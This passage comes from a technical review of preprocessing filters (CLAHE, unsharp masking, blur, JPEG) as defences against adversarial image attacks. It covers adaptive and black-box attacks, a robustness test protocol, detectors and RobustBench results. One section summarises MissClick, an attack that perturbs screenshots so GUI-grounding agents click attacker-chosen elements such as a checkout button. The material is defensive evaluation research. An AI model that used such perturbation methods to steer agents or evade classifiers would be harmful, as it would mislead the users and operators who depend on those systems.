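- It used momentum, so that each step kept some of the direction of earlier ones and random errors partly cancelled out.

Short tests concealed the difference. The table compares the standard attack with one that had the improved loss and gradient but not the momentum:

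| Attack | 50 steps | 200 steps | 800 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard EOT | 82.34% | 73.36% | 71.70% |
| Improved loss and gradient | 80.10% | 63.75% | 51.68% |

After 50 steps, the two attacks look almost equally ineffective. Accuracy under the standard attack then levels off above 70%, and a researcher could easily mistake this figure for the true robust accuracy. Accuracy under the best attack takes more than 1,000 steps to level off.

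An ordinary adversarially trained network, with no transformations, kept 37.10% accuracy at the same budget, but its accuracy on clean images was lower (78.25%). On the small CIFAR-10 photographs, the random defence kept 29.91% accuracy under the best attack with a budget of eight grey levels, so it gave some protection there, though less than adversarial training, which kept 45.30%.

The closest to a direct test of sharpening is an experiment that applied one group of transformations at a time. The group with sharpening also included random changes to brightness, contrast and colour. With this group, the classifier had 98.31% accuracy on clean images and 0.00% under a 200-step attack. Accuracy under attack was also 0.00% with blurs alone and with edge filters alone, and 8.35% with random noise. Although the attack had a large budget and the classifier was trained with the transformations,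 these results are no evidence that sharpening resists an attacker who includes it in the attack.

### Attackers who don't know the filter

A defender may reply that real attackers rarely have this much information. Someone uploading a picture to a website can't see which filters the server applies, so a non-adaptive test may approximate their attack fairly well. Athalye and colleagues themselves mention that quilting may be stronger when the attacker lacks full details of the process. The strength of this reply depends on how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker has to guess the filter.

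*Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition* (Croft, Du and colleagues, 2025) examines systems that find a face in a photograph, crop and resize it, and compare it with known faces. The attackers are people who alter their own photographs to avoid recognition. They had access to the recognition network, but not always to the face detector. The tests used 3,000 photographs of 300 people, seven face detectors and three attacks.

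Nearly every attack succeeded when the attacker assumed the right detector, but the success rate fell by as much as 78 percentage points, to 22%, when the attacker assumed the wrong one. This supports the defender's reply, since some attacks usually failed when the attacker was wrong about just one preprocessing step.

But the attackers could recover much of their lost success by preparing for several kinds of preprocessing. Croft and colleagues changed the attacks to average the loss function over nine versions of the preprocessing at each step, five with different face detectors and four with different resizing. This applies EOT to the attacker's own uncertainty about the preprocessing. For one attack, LowKey, success against a system using OpenCV's detector rose from 66% to 90%, while the average change to the image stayed about the same. However, the attackers drew their detectors from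 the same software library as the target system, so the target's detector was among the ones they could choose from. An attacker guessing at CLAHE or unsharp masking has similarly few options to consider.

The choice of resizing method made little difference, except for one attack that was weak even when the methods matched. Changing the crop moves the face within the network's input, while changing the resizing method alters only the pixel values. Enhancement filters also alter only the pixel values, though much more than resizing does. The 78-point drop therefore probably overstates what hiding a contrast filter would achieve.

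An attacker on the four-pixel classifier can prepare for both cases with a small increase in budget, from 0.75 to 0.8. The perturbation (−0.8, −0.3, −0.8, +0.8) brings the score exactly to zero whether the filter is on or off, so the attacker no longer has to know about the filter.

An attacker who can send images to the system can also attack it without identifying the filter. *Beware the Black-Box* (Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin, 2020) describes an attacker who has some of the training images, submits them to the defended system and trains a new network on the labels it returns. The attacker then computes perturbations on this network, which has learned to imitate the filter and classifier together. Of the nine defences in the study, which included BaRT, seven improved on an undefended network by less than 25% against attackers without access to the weights.

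Keeping the filter secret also does not help if the attacker can alter the image after it has been filtered, because the filter then has no effect on the perturbation, whatever its settings. *FAdeML* (2018), a study of noise filters, includes this case.

A system can make it harder for an attacker to learn by trial and error. *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs* (2023) assumes that real security systems record users' queries and can slow or block an attacker. Any protection then comes from the limit on queries, and a defender who relies on that limit should test with a realistic number of queries.

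### A test protocol

The tests below all use the same few hundred images, saved as 8-bit files after each attack. In each test, the defender has already fixed the filter's settings.

1. **Baseline.** Measure clean accuracy with and without the filter, then attack the bare classifier with PGD. An ordinary network should have almost no accuracy left at a budget of eight grey levels. If it does, the attack code probably has a fault.
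2. **Non-adaptive attack.** Pass those attacked images through the filter. The result is the most favourable figure for the defender, and the one that studies such as the chest X-ray experiment appear to report.
3. **Adaptive attack.** Recompute the perturbations with the filter included, using exact gradients for Gaussian unsharp masking and high-frequency emphasis. For CLAHE, try both the do-nothing substitute and a differentiable version. If the filter has random settings, average over at least ten draws per step and judge the results on new draws.
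4. **Gradient-free attack.** Run an attack that uses only the system's labels. The Boundary Attack, from *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2017), starts with a change large enough to fool the classifier and shrinks it while the label stays wrong. It doesn't matter to this attack whether the filter has a gradient.
5. **More steps and larger budgets.** Double the number of steps until accuracy stops falling. Athalye and colleagues used between 100 and 10,000. Then repeat the test at several budgets.

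The adaptive attack should recompute the filter's output at every step. Croft and colleagues found that their perturbations slightly shifted the region the face detector selected. This weakened attacks that assumed the original region, even though the attacker knew which detector the system used. CLAHE's brightness map also shifts when the image is perturbed, so a test that reuses the clean image's map will underestimate how strong an attack can be.

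A gradient-free attack is most useful for testing CLAHE, whose gradients are the least trustworthy. It is less informative about filters with random settings, because the same image may get different labels on different queries. Mahmood and colleagues report claims that label-only attacks do badly against random defences, so a failed attack there is little evidence that the defence works.

A quick check of the substitute gradient can save a lot of computing time. The tester moves each image one grey level along the gradient, runs the real filter and classifier, and sees whether the loss has gone up. If it rises for only about half the images, the gradient is no better than a random direction.

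The final robust accuracy should count an image as correct only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose PGD leaves 60 of 100 images correctly labelled and a gradient-free attack leaves 55, but only 40 are correctly labelled under both. Robust accuracy is then 40%, since an attacker can try each method and keep whichever works.

Some results show that the attack has failed and the measured accuracy is too high. Most of these signs come from Athalye and colleagues:

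| Result | Why it points to a failed attack |
|---|---|
| FGSM fools more images than PGD | PGD can search the same range more thoroughly, so it has probably got stuck |
| A transfer or gradient-free attack beats the adaptive one | An attacker with less information shouldn't do better |
| Random changes within the budget fool the system where PGD doesn't | The gradient is leading the search away from perturbations that work |
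| Accuracy levels off or rises as the budget grows | A larger budget still allows every smaller perturbation |
| Accuracy is above guessing at a budget of 128 grey levels | The attacker could turn every image into the same flat grey |

A transfer attack showed that one of the ICLR defences, which replaces each pixel value with a row of on–off digits, was weaker than it had seemed. Combined with adversarial training, the defence kept 80% accuracy under its creators' own white-box attack but only 67% under perturbations computed on another network. BPDA with a smooth version of the digits later reduced accuracy to 30%, well below that of adversarial training alone.

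When one of these signs appears, the tester should fix the attack and rerun the test. A better substitute, more random draws or a simpler loss may be enough. The tester should not report the accuracy from the failed attack as evidence for the filter.

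## Using a filter to detect attacks or to support adversarial training

A filter that doesn't restore the right label may still change the classifier's output enough to reveal the attack. The operator can then reject the image or pass it to a person. A filter may also add some robustness to an adversarially trained network.

### Comparing outputs before and after filtering

Xu, Evans and Qi introduced a detection method called "feature squeezing" in 2018. The system classifies each image with and without a filter that discards fine variation, for example by reducing the number of brightness levels. A clean image should get much the same output both times. A perturbation tuned to exact pixel values may stop working once the filter changes them, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests an attack.

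Mukta and colleagues measure the difference by adding up the changes in the probabilities of all the labels:

δ = |p₁(x) − p₁(f(x))| + |p₂(x) − p₂(f(x))| + …

Here f is the filter and p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities of the labels. The sum ranges from 0, when the outputs are identical, to 2, when no label has a nonzero probability in both. The system flags an image if δ exceeds a threshold τ, which the defender sets using clean images.

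A filter can help detect an attack without correcting the label. Suppose an attacked photograph of a cat gets a probability of 0.90 for "dog" and 0.05 for "fox", and filtering swaps the two probabilities. Both answers are wrong, but δ is 0.85 + 0.85 = 1.7.

An attacker who knows about the detector needs a perturbation that produces the same wrong label with and without the filter. PGD can search for one by raising the loss while keeping δ small, and Mukta and colleagues acknowledge that this could evade their rule. In the earlier four-pixel example, a budget just above 0.8 flips both labels, so comparing them would not reveal the attack.

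### Recovery on networks for small devices

A September 2026 study by Mukta and colleagues concerns cameras and other small devices that run the classifier themselves. MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, two networks built for such devices, save computation by filtering each channel separately before combining the channels. ResNet50 is a larger, conventional network.

The study tested six ways of removing fine variation: Gaussian blur, JPEG compression, median filtering, fewer brightness levels, shrinking and re-enlarging, and blur followed by JPEG. It did not test CLAHE, unsharp masking or high-frequency emphasis. The attack was non-adaptive FGSM on 500 images. The best recovery at a budget of 0.001 was:

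| Network | Parameters | Best filter | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 25.6 million | 16 brightness levels | 52.23% |
| MobileNetV2 | 3.4 million | Blur, then JPEG | 25.99% |
| EfficientNetB0 | 5.3 million | JPEG at quality 50, or blur with σ = 1 | 0.60% |

At larger budgets, recovery on MobileNetV2 stayed below 9%. Mukta and colleagues attribute the poor results to the design of the two small networks, but a scaling error could explain part of the pattern. For EfficientNetB0, they report a PSNR of 4.56 dB at every budget, which corresponds to a typical change of about 150 grey levels, although their largest budget allowed only 13 on the stated pixel scale. They attribute this PSNR to the network's internal scaling and exclude it from their comparison of image quality. If the attacked images also reached the network on the wrong scale, they would have been unrecognisable, which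 would explain why every attack succeeded at the smallest budget and no filter helped.

The transfer results are also odd. Perturbations computed on MobileNetV2 fooled ResNet50 every time, and vice versa, even at a budget of 0.001. Direct attacks at that budget succeeded on only 94.20% of images for ResNet50 and 90.80% for MobileNetV2. Transferred attacks should not succeed more often than direct ones, so the experiment needs repeating before anyone uses it to choose a network.

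### A detection rule that contradicts its evidence

Mukta and colleagues propose using the filters for detection instead, based on their results for EfficientNetB0. Four of the 14 settings show the pattern:

| Filter | Clean images that lost the right label | Attacked images that regained it |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian blur, σ = 0.5 | 8.2% | 0.2% |
| JPEG, quality 75 | 15.8% | 0.4% |
| 16 brightness levels | 43.0% | 0.2% |
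| Median, 5 × 5 | 44.8% | 0.0% |

They conclude that filtering changes the output for clean images and leaves it almost unchanged for attacked ones. But their rule flags an image when filtering changes its output a lot. If their description is right, the rule would flag clean images and let attacked ones through.

Reversing the rule to flag images whose labels stay the same would not help much. The 5 × 5 median filter left the labels of 55.2% of clean images unchanged, so all of these would be false alarms. With the lightest blur, the false alarm rate on clean images would be 91.8%.

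The table also can't show that the outputs for attacked images stayed the same. Its last column counts only labels that became correct, so it leaves out changes from one wrong label to another, even though these would make δ large. The original rule might therefore work better than the table suggests. Mukta and colleagues report no values of δ for clean or attacked images, so they have not tested the rule.

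### The false-alarm figures a detector needs

A usable test would fix τ in advance, then measure the share of clean images flagged and the share of successful attacks caught on new images. Repeating this over many thresholds gives a ROC curve, which shows the false alarm rate at each detection rate. Mukta and colleagues leave this to future work.

The false-alarm rate has to be very low because attacks are usually rare. Suppose a website receives 10,000 images a day and attackers have altered ten of them. If the site flags any image whose label changes under the lightest blur, the 8.2% rate for clean images produces about 819 false alarms. Even if the site catches all ten attacks, only one alarm in 83 is real. At a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, about half of the alarms would be real.

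Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many images. If a detector raises no false alarms on 500 clean images, its true rate could still be about 0.6%. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.1% takes roughly 3,000 clean images without a false alarm.

The images should also resemble those the system will receive. The edge-device study used only images that three networks had labelled correctly, so its 500 images were probably easier than average. Borderline images are more likely to change label when filtered, so including them would raise the false-alarm rate above the figures in the table.

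Enhancement filters also change the labels of some unattacked images. In Lin and colleagues' wrist X-ray study, CLAHE with a clip limit of 2 made the classifier miss 70 more fractures and raise nine fewer false alarms, so it changed the labels of at least 79 of the 640 unattacked images (12%). A detector that compared labels with and without CLAHE would have wrongly flagged all of these as attacks.

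### A detector trained on equalized images

The local-equalization detector from Yin, Zhu and colleagues (2023) never looks at the classifier's output. It searches the image itself for traces of a perturbation, in three steps:

1. Equalize each colour channel locally, using the histogram of a window that slides across the image. For ImageNet photographs the window is 27 pixels wide.
2. Apply a high-pass filter to remove broad shapes and keep fine detail.
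3. Pass the result to a ResNet50 trained to answer "clean" or "attacked".

The equalization has no clip limit, so it can amplify faint variation very strongly. If 73 of the 729 pixels in a window share a grey level, the gain there is 255 × 73 ÷ 729, or about 26. The second step uses a Butterworth filter, whose gain at a distance D from the centre of the Fourier image is

H = 1 ÷ [1 + (D₀ ÷ D)⁴]

With the chosen cutoff of D₀ = 56, the gain is 0.06 at a distance of 28, 0.5 at 56 and 0.94 at 112.

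On CIFAR-10, the detector classified 97.5% of images correctly under FGSM, 97.7% under PGD and 96.8% under DeepFool. It reached 98.2% on ImageNet photographs with a universal perturbation, a single pattern that fools the classifier on most images. The same network trained on unequalized images scored only about four percentage points lower, so most of the performance came from training on examples of the attacks.

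That dependence on training examples shows when the attack changes. For detectors trained and tested on attacks against ResNet50, detection accuracy was:

| Trained on | Tested on FGSM | Tested on iterative FGSM | Tested on PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 99.5% | 62.4% | 96.2% |
| Iterative FGSM | 96.2% | 98.3% | 97.2% |
| PGD | 99.4% | 53.8% | 99.5% |

Yin and colleagues attribute this to the size of the perturbations. Iterative FGSM changed the images about half as much as PGD did, and a detector trained only on larger changes misses smaller ones. Training on the smallest perturbations therefore seems best, but it isn't always enough. A detector trained on iterative FGSM against VGG19 scored only 53.4% on the same attack against ResNet152. The lowest score in the cross-network tests was 49.3%, about what guessing would achieve if half the test images were clean.

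The stated budget for FGSM and PGD is 0.3 on a 0–1 scale, or about 76 grey levels. A change that large is easy to see in a photograph. The measured size of the ImageNet perturbations implies about eight grey levels, assuming images of 224 × 224 pixels, so the ImageNet results are probably more relevant to realistic attacks than the CIFAR-10 results.

Yin and colleagues do not report a false-alarm rate or results against an adaptive attack. If the detector were wrong equally often on clean and adversarial images, 97.7% accuracy would mean flagging 2.3% of clean images. An adaptive attacker would compute perturbations against the classifier and the detector together, using BPDA to approximate gradients through the equalization. Smooth perturbations might also escape detection, since the high-pass filter removes most slow variation. Noisy or heavily sharpened photographs could cause false alarms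 because they also contain fine, irregular detail.

### Blocking the attacker's chosen outcome

A filter can defeat an attacker who needs one particular wrong answer, even if the system still makes a mistake. *MissClick*, the August 2026 attack on models that locate screen elements, measures targeted and untargeted success separately. OS-Atlas and UGround receive a screenshot and an instruction and return the position to click. An untargeted attack succeeds if the click misses the right element, while a targeted attack succeeds only if the click lands on an element the attacker chose, such as a checkout button.

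The attacks could change each pixel by up to 16 grey levels and ran for 100 steps. Neither took account of the filter:

| Model and filter | Clean accuracy | Untargeted success | Targeted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OS-Atlas, none | 84.20% | 75.07% | 44.86% |
| OS-Atlas, JPEG at quality 75 | 79.25% | 19.61% | 4.55% |
| OS-Atlas, blur with σ = 1 | 80.82% | 20.92% | 3.12% |
| UGround, none | 88.29% | 72.93% | 62.67% |
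| UGround, JPEG at quality 75 | 87.50% | 16.83% | 3.75% |
| UGround, blur with σ = 1 | 87.66% | 13.09% | 2.25% |

Both filters nearly eliminated targeted attacks. Some of the remaining untargeted "successes" are probably errors caused by the filter rather than the attack. JPEG compression alone made OS-Atlas fail on at least 63 (about 6%) of the 1,071 tasks it had got right on clean screenshots, so it might account for up to a third of the 19.61% untargeted success rate.

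*MissClick* limits these results to non-adaptive attacks.

### Adding noise and a bilateral filter to adversarial training

In *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (CVPR 2026), Stalder, Grewe and colleagues add random noise to each image and then smooth it repeatedly with a bilateral filter. Like a Gaussian blur, this filter averages neighbouring pixels, but it gives less weight to pixels of a different brightness. In most passes, a neighbour that differs by eight grey levels keeps 82% of the weight it would have in a Gaussian blur, and one that differs by 40 keeps less than 1%. The filter therefore smooths faint variation and preserves strong edges.

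In theory, combining noise and smoothing helps because they stop different attacks. If a smoothing filter halves every perturbation, an attacker who needs a change of five levels at the classifier must change the file by ten, which exceeds a budget of eight. Attacks that need only a small change still get through. Noise shifts the attacked image at random, so it defeats a perturbation that works only within a narrow range of pixel values. Noise fails when most nearby images are also misclassified.

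This argument depends on a filter that shrinks perturbations and leaves clean images unchanged. Stalder and colleagues acknowledge that every real filter alters clean images. Sharpening also fails the first condition because it enlarges fine perturbations. The results for bilateral filtering therefore may not hold for CLAHE or unsharp masking.

To separate the two parts, Stalder and colleagues trained small networks on CIFAR-10 with each of them and attacked the results with a budget of about eight grey levels. The third column gives accuracy under a ten-step version of PGD, and the last under an EOT attack, which averages over the noise:

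| Defence | Clean | PGD | EOT |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74.5% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| Ten bilateral filters | 69.0% | 1.0% | 1.2% |
| Noise | 68.5% | 25.5% | 12.0% |
| Noise and ten filters | 67.9% | 36.5% | 18.9% |
| Noise and 50 filters at test time | 67.4% | 47.3% | 30.8% |
| Fast adversarial training only | 71.0% | 48.1% | 40.3% |

The bilateral filter gives almost no protection alone, but adding it to noise raises accuracy by seven points under the EOT attack. Even a quick form of adversarial training does better than the best combination. The EOT attack averaged only two random draws per step, so a more thorough attack might further lower the accuracy achieved with noise. On a set of larger photographs, noise alone did about as well as noise and filtering together.

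Anyone repeating this should check the noise setting in the published code. The paper gives a variance of 0.032, or a standard deviation of about 46 grey levels. The bilateral filter would preserve most noise that strong, as it does edges. If 0.032 is the standard deviation instead, it equals only about eight grey levels.

Stalder and colleagues then added noise and filtering to adversarially trained networks. The attack was AutoAttack, first in its standard form and then with EOT:

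| Network | Training only | With noise and filter | With noise and filter, EOT | Gain under EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-4 | 58.28% | 67.24% | 62.36% | 4.1 points |
| WRN-28-10 | 61.60% | 69.60% | 67.2% | 5.6 points |
| WRN-28-10, longer training | 64.40% | 73.08% | 70.9% | 6.5 points |
| WRN-82-12 | 71.41% | 74.32% | 73.00% | 1.6 points |

Most of the robustness comes from training, which accounts for 64.4 of the 70.9 points in the third row. For the smallest network, averaging over the noise removed more than half of the apparent gain. The comparison in the last row is less even, because the figure for training alone comes from another paper, whose network used three times as many synthetic images. Clean accuracy in that row was 93.04% without the preprocessing and 90.12% with it. None of these experiments tested the filter without noise, so its own contribution is unknown.

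Stalder and colleagues also attacked their own defence by ignoring its noise and following the gradient through the bilateral filters. The defence still helped, but its advantage no longer grew at larger budgets. They suspect that the filter had prevented the other attacks from obtaining useful gradients. The gain measured under the new attack may also be too high, because the attack ran for at most ten steps and assumes that filtering the noise-free image gives the average of the filtered noisy ones, which is true of a linear filter but not of a bilateral one.

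### Current results for adversarial training

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust classifiers with AutoAttack and also records the lowest accuracy known from any attack. Its top CIFAR-10 network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), reaches 93.68% accuracy on clean images and 73.71% under attacks with a budget of eight grey levels. The 73.00% for noise and bilateral filtering would rank third.

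MeanSparse, the second-placed entry, adds an operation inside the top network and appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. An attack using BPDA then reduced the figure to 73.10%, slightly below the network without the addition. The same thing happened on CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 categories, where RobustBench lists a fall from 44.78% to 42.25%. A filter that adds one or two points to a trained network's robust accuracy could lose them in the same way.

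The table below lists the best results on the three main image sets. The last column, from Bunzel, shows the average loss of clean accuracy compared with ordinary networks of the same or a similar design.

| Images | Budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Average clean loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8 levels | 93.68% | 73.71% | 7.6 points |
| CIFAR-100 | 8 levels | 75.22% | 42.66% | 17.5 points |
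| ImageNet | 4 levels | 78.80% | 62.12% | 8.5 points |

The ImageNet entry also uses MeanSparse, and its 62.12% is an AutoAttack score, which a BPDA attack might lower. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024, so the list may not include the latest progress.

### Choosing by situation

A defender facing known transfer attacks can collect samples and test filters on them. JPEG compression at quality 75 and a light blur are sensible baselines. CLAHE or sharpening is worth using only if it corrects more of the attacked images than these baselines do, for the same loss of accuracy on clean images. A trained detector also suits this case, provided its training set includes very faint perturbations and attacks computed on several networks. It will need new training examples whenever the attackers change their tools.

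Adversarial training is the better starting point against an attacker with full access. Noise or a filter can be added afterwards, but any gain counts only if it survives an attack on the whole system, including the added step. Liang and Pun found that sharpening helped adversarially trained models only slightly, even against transfer attacks, so there is little support for adding it. An operator who can't retrain the classifier should assume that an attacker with full access will fool it, and should have a person confirm any decision an attacker would have reason to target.

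On a small device, an adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design, because the extra computation happens during training. Detecting attacks by comparing the network's outputs for the original and filtered images roughly doubles the running time, because each image is classified twice. Mukta and colleagues put the overhead at under a millisecond, but that figure leaves out the second classification. They also suggest switching to a network like ResNet50, which took more than twice as long per image as MobileNetV2 and still misclassified almost half the images under their weakest attack.

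A medical classifier trained with CLAHE should keep it at the same settings, because removing it can lower accuracy. The hospital should treat CLAHE as part of the classifier, not as a defence, so attack tests and adversarial training have to include it. Comparing outputs with and without CLAHE would be a poor way to detect attacks, because the classifier was not trained on unenhanced scans. A more reasonable experiment is to compare the outputs for the original scan and a lightly compressed copy, with CLAHE applied to both. The hospital should measure the false-alarm rate separately for healthy and sick patients, and send flagged scans to a radiologist.
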